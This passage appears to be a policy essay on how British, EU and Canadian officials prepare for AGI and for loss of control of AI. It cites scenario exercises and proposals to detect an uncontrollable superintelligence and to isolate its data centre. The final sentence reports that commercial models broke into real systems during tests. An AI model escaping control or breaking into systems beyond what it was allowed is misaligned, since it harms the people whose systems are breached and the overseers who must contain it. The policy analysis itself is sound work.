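*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, examined staff, budgets and legal powers. It drew on a review of about 300 publications, carried out between July and November 2025. The report said AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared.

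They asked whether governments could follow developments in frontier AI, whether Europe had enough computing power, talent and bargaining power, and whether its plans were coherent. Britain followed developments far better than the EU. By informed estimates, at least 300 full-time staff at AISI and its parent department worked on AI policy and tracking the technology. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of AISI's initial funding, and had no mandate for defence or national security because these remain national responsibilities. France had created an AI safety body that could work on national security, but critics doubted that its budget was stable. Germany had AI specialists in several ministries, including defence, but no equivalent of AISI.

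Negele and colleagues also found that the EU's Strategic Compass, its plan for security and defence, does not treat AGI as a distinct challenge, which matches the pattern in the table. But the core review covered only publications in English, so it could have missed defence papers in French or German. The staffing estimate came from a single British government source. A government's specialists may also know a great deal that never appears in its strategies.

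The Privy Council Office held its scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, under the Chatham House Rule. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. It doesn't name the participants or their departments, so outsiders can't tell how senior the officials were or whether the defence department sent anyone.

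The participants discussed scenarios for 2030 from a background paper they had received beforehand. These ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, "including the possibility" of AGI or superintelligence within five years. This finding does not predict that such systems will arrive in that time, and the report does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

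According to the discussion summary, much of the concern was about less extreme futures. One participant expected the adoption of existing AI to "entirely change the national security landscape" even if the technology stopped improving. Others worried that security services might miss important changes because of institutional inertia. In the scenario where the United States controls the only superintelligence, several participants thought the main risk was nuclear war, perhaps because a rival would attack before it fell too far behind.

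The report's co-author da Mota later emphasised a different danger, arguing in the 2026 forum *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* that the greatest security risk from AI was its potential to irreversibly change how people acquire and check knowledge. Only one of the forum's four expert contributors discussed AGI.

The subject came up in the British parliament because of MI5. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted McCallum's 2025 warning in a question for debate on 8 January 2026 and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate reviews published work and did not involve an inquiry with witnesses.

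The briefing describes a RAND study of loss-of-control incidents, commissioned by the government. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers have containment plans, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. More than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, which campaigns to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs in December 2025 that she was considering legislation in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

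### Prudence or a failure of warning

Officials have good reasons to say little about AGI. Experts still disagree on what the term means, and officials face more immediate dangers. MI5's caseload of threats from hostile states has quadrupled in a decade, and there were more than 50 arrests in Iran-linked operations in twelve months, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

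Hype is also a risk. Negele and colleagues point out that most new technologies do not suddenly change the balance of military power. Some participants in the Ottawa exercise thought the mere perception that a country had superintelligence could lead to conflict. If they are right, officials who talk carelessly about AGI could do harm even if nobody ever builds it.

These arguments justify caution more than silence. MI5 set up its AI centre despite having the same heavy caseload. The British scenarios avoided the problem of definition by describing what AI could do. If officials say nothing, most of the discussion will come from companies that profit from excitement about AI.

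Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 does not address security or military matters. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, writing in the same forum as da Mota, considers this a serious failure. He argues that the worst risks from advanced AI may be irreversible, so a warning after the event would be useless. He wants the government to name loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as security concerns, and to assign them a mandate and a budget.

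Ministries can arguably do much useful preparation without mentioning AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list "no regrets" measures that would help in most futures, such as securing computers against attack, limiting access to tools for biological synthesis and monitoring AI incidents. Cyber agencies already press for better computer security. Naming a problem in an official document also doesn't guarantee action. A year after Mario Draghi's prominent report on the EU's competitiveness, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations.

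But some preparations make sense only if a government takes loss of control seriously. For the scenario with an uncontrollable superintelligence, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose ways to detect such a system early, internationally coordinated plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs, and arrangements for living through a long internet shutdown. A department is unlikely to pay for any of this if its plans don't cover loss of control.

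Leaving AGI out of these assessments is easier to defend than leaving out loss of control. AGI may not arrive for decades, if at all, but by the summer of 2026 commercial models had already broken into real systems during tests.
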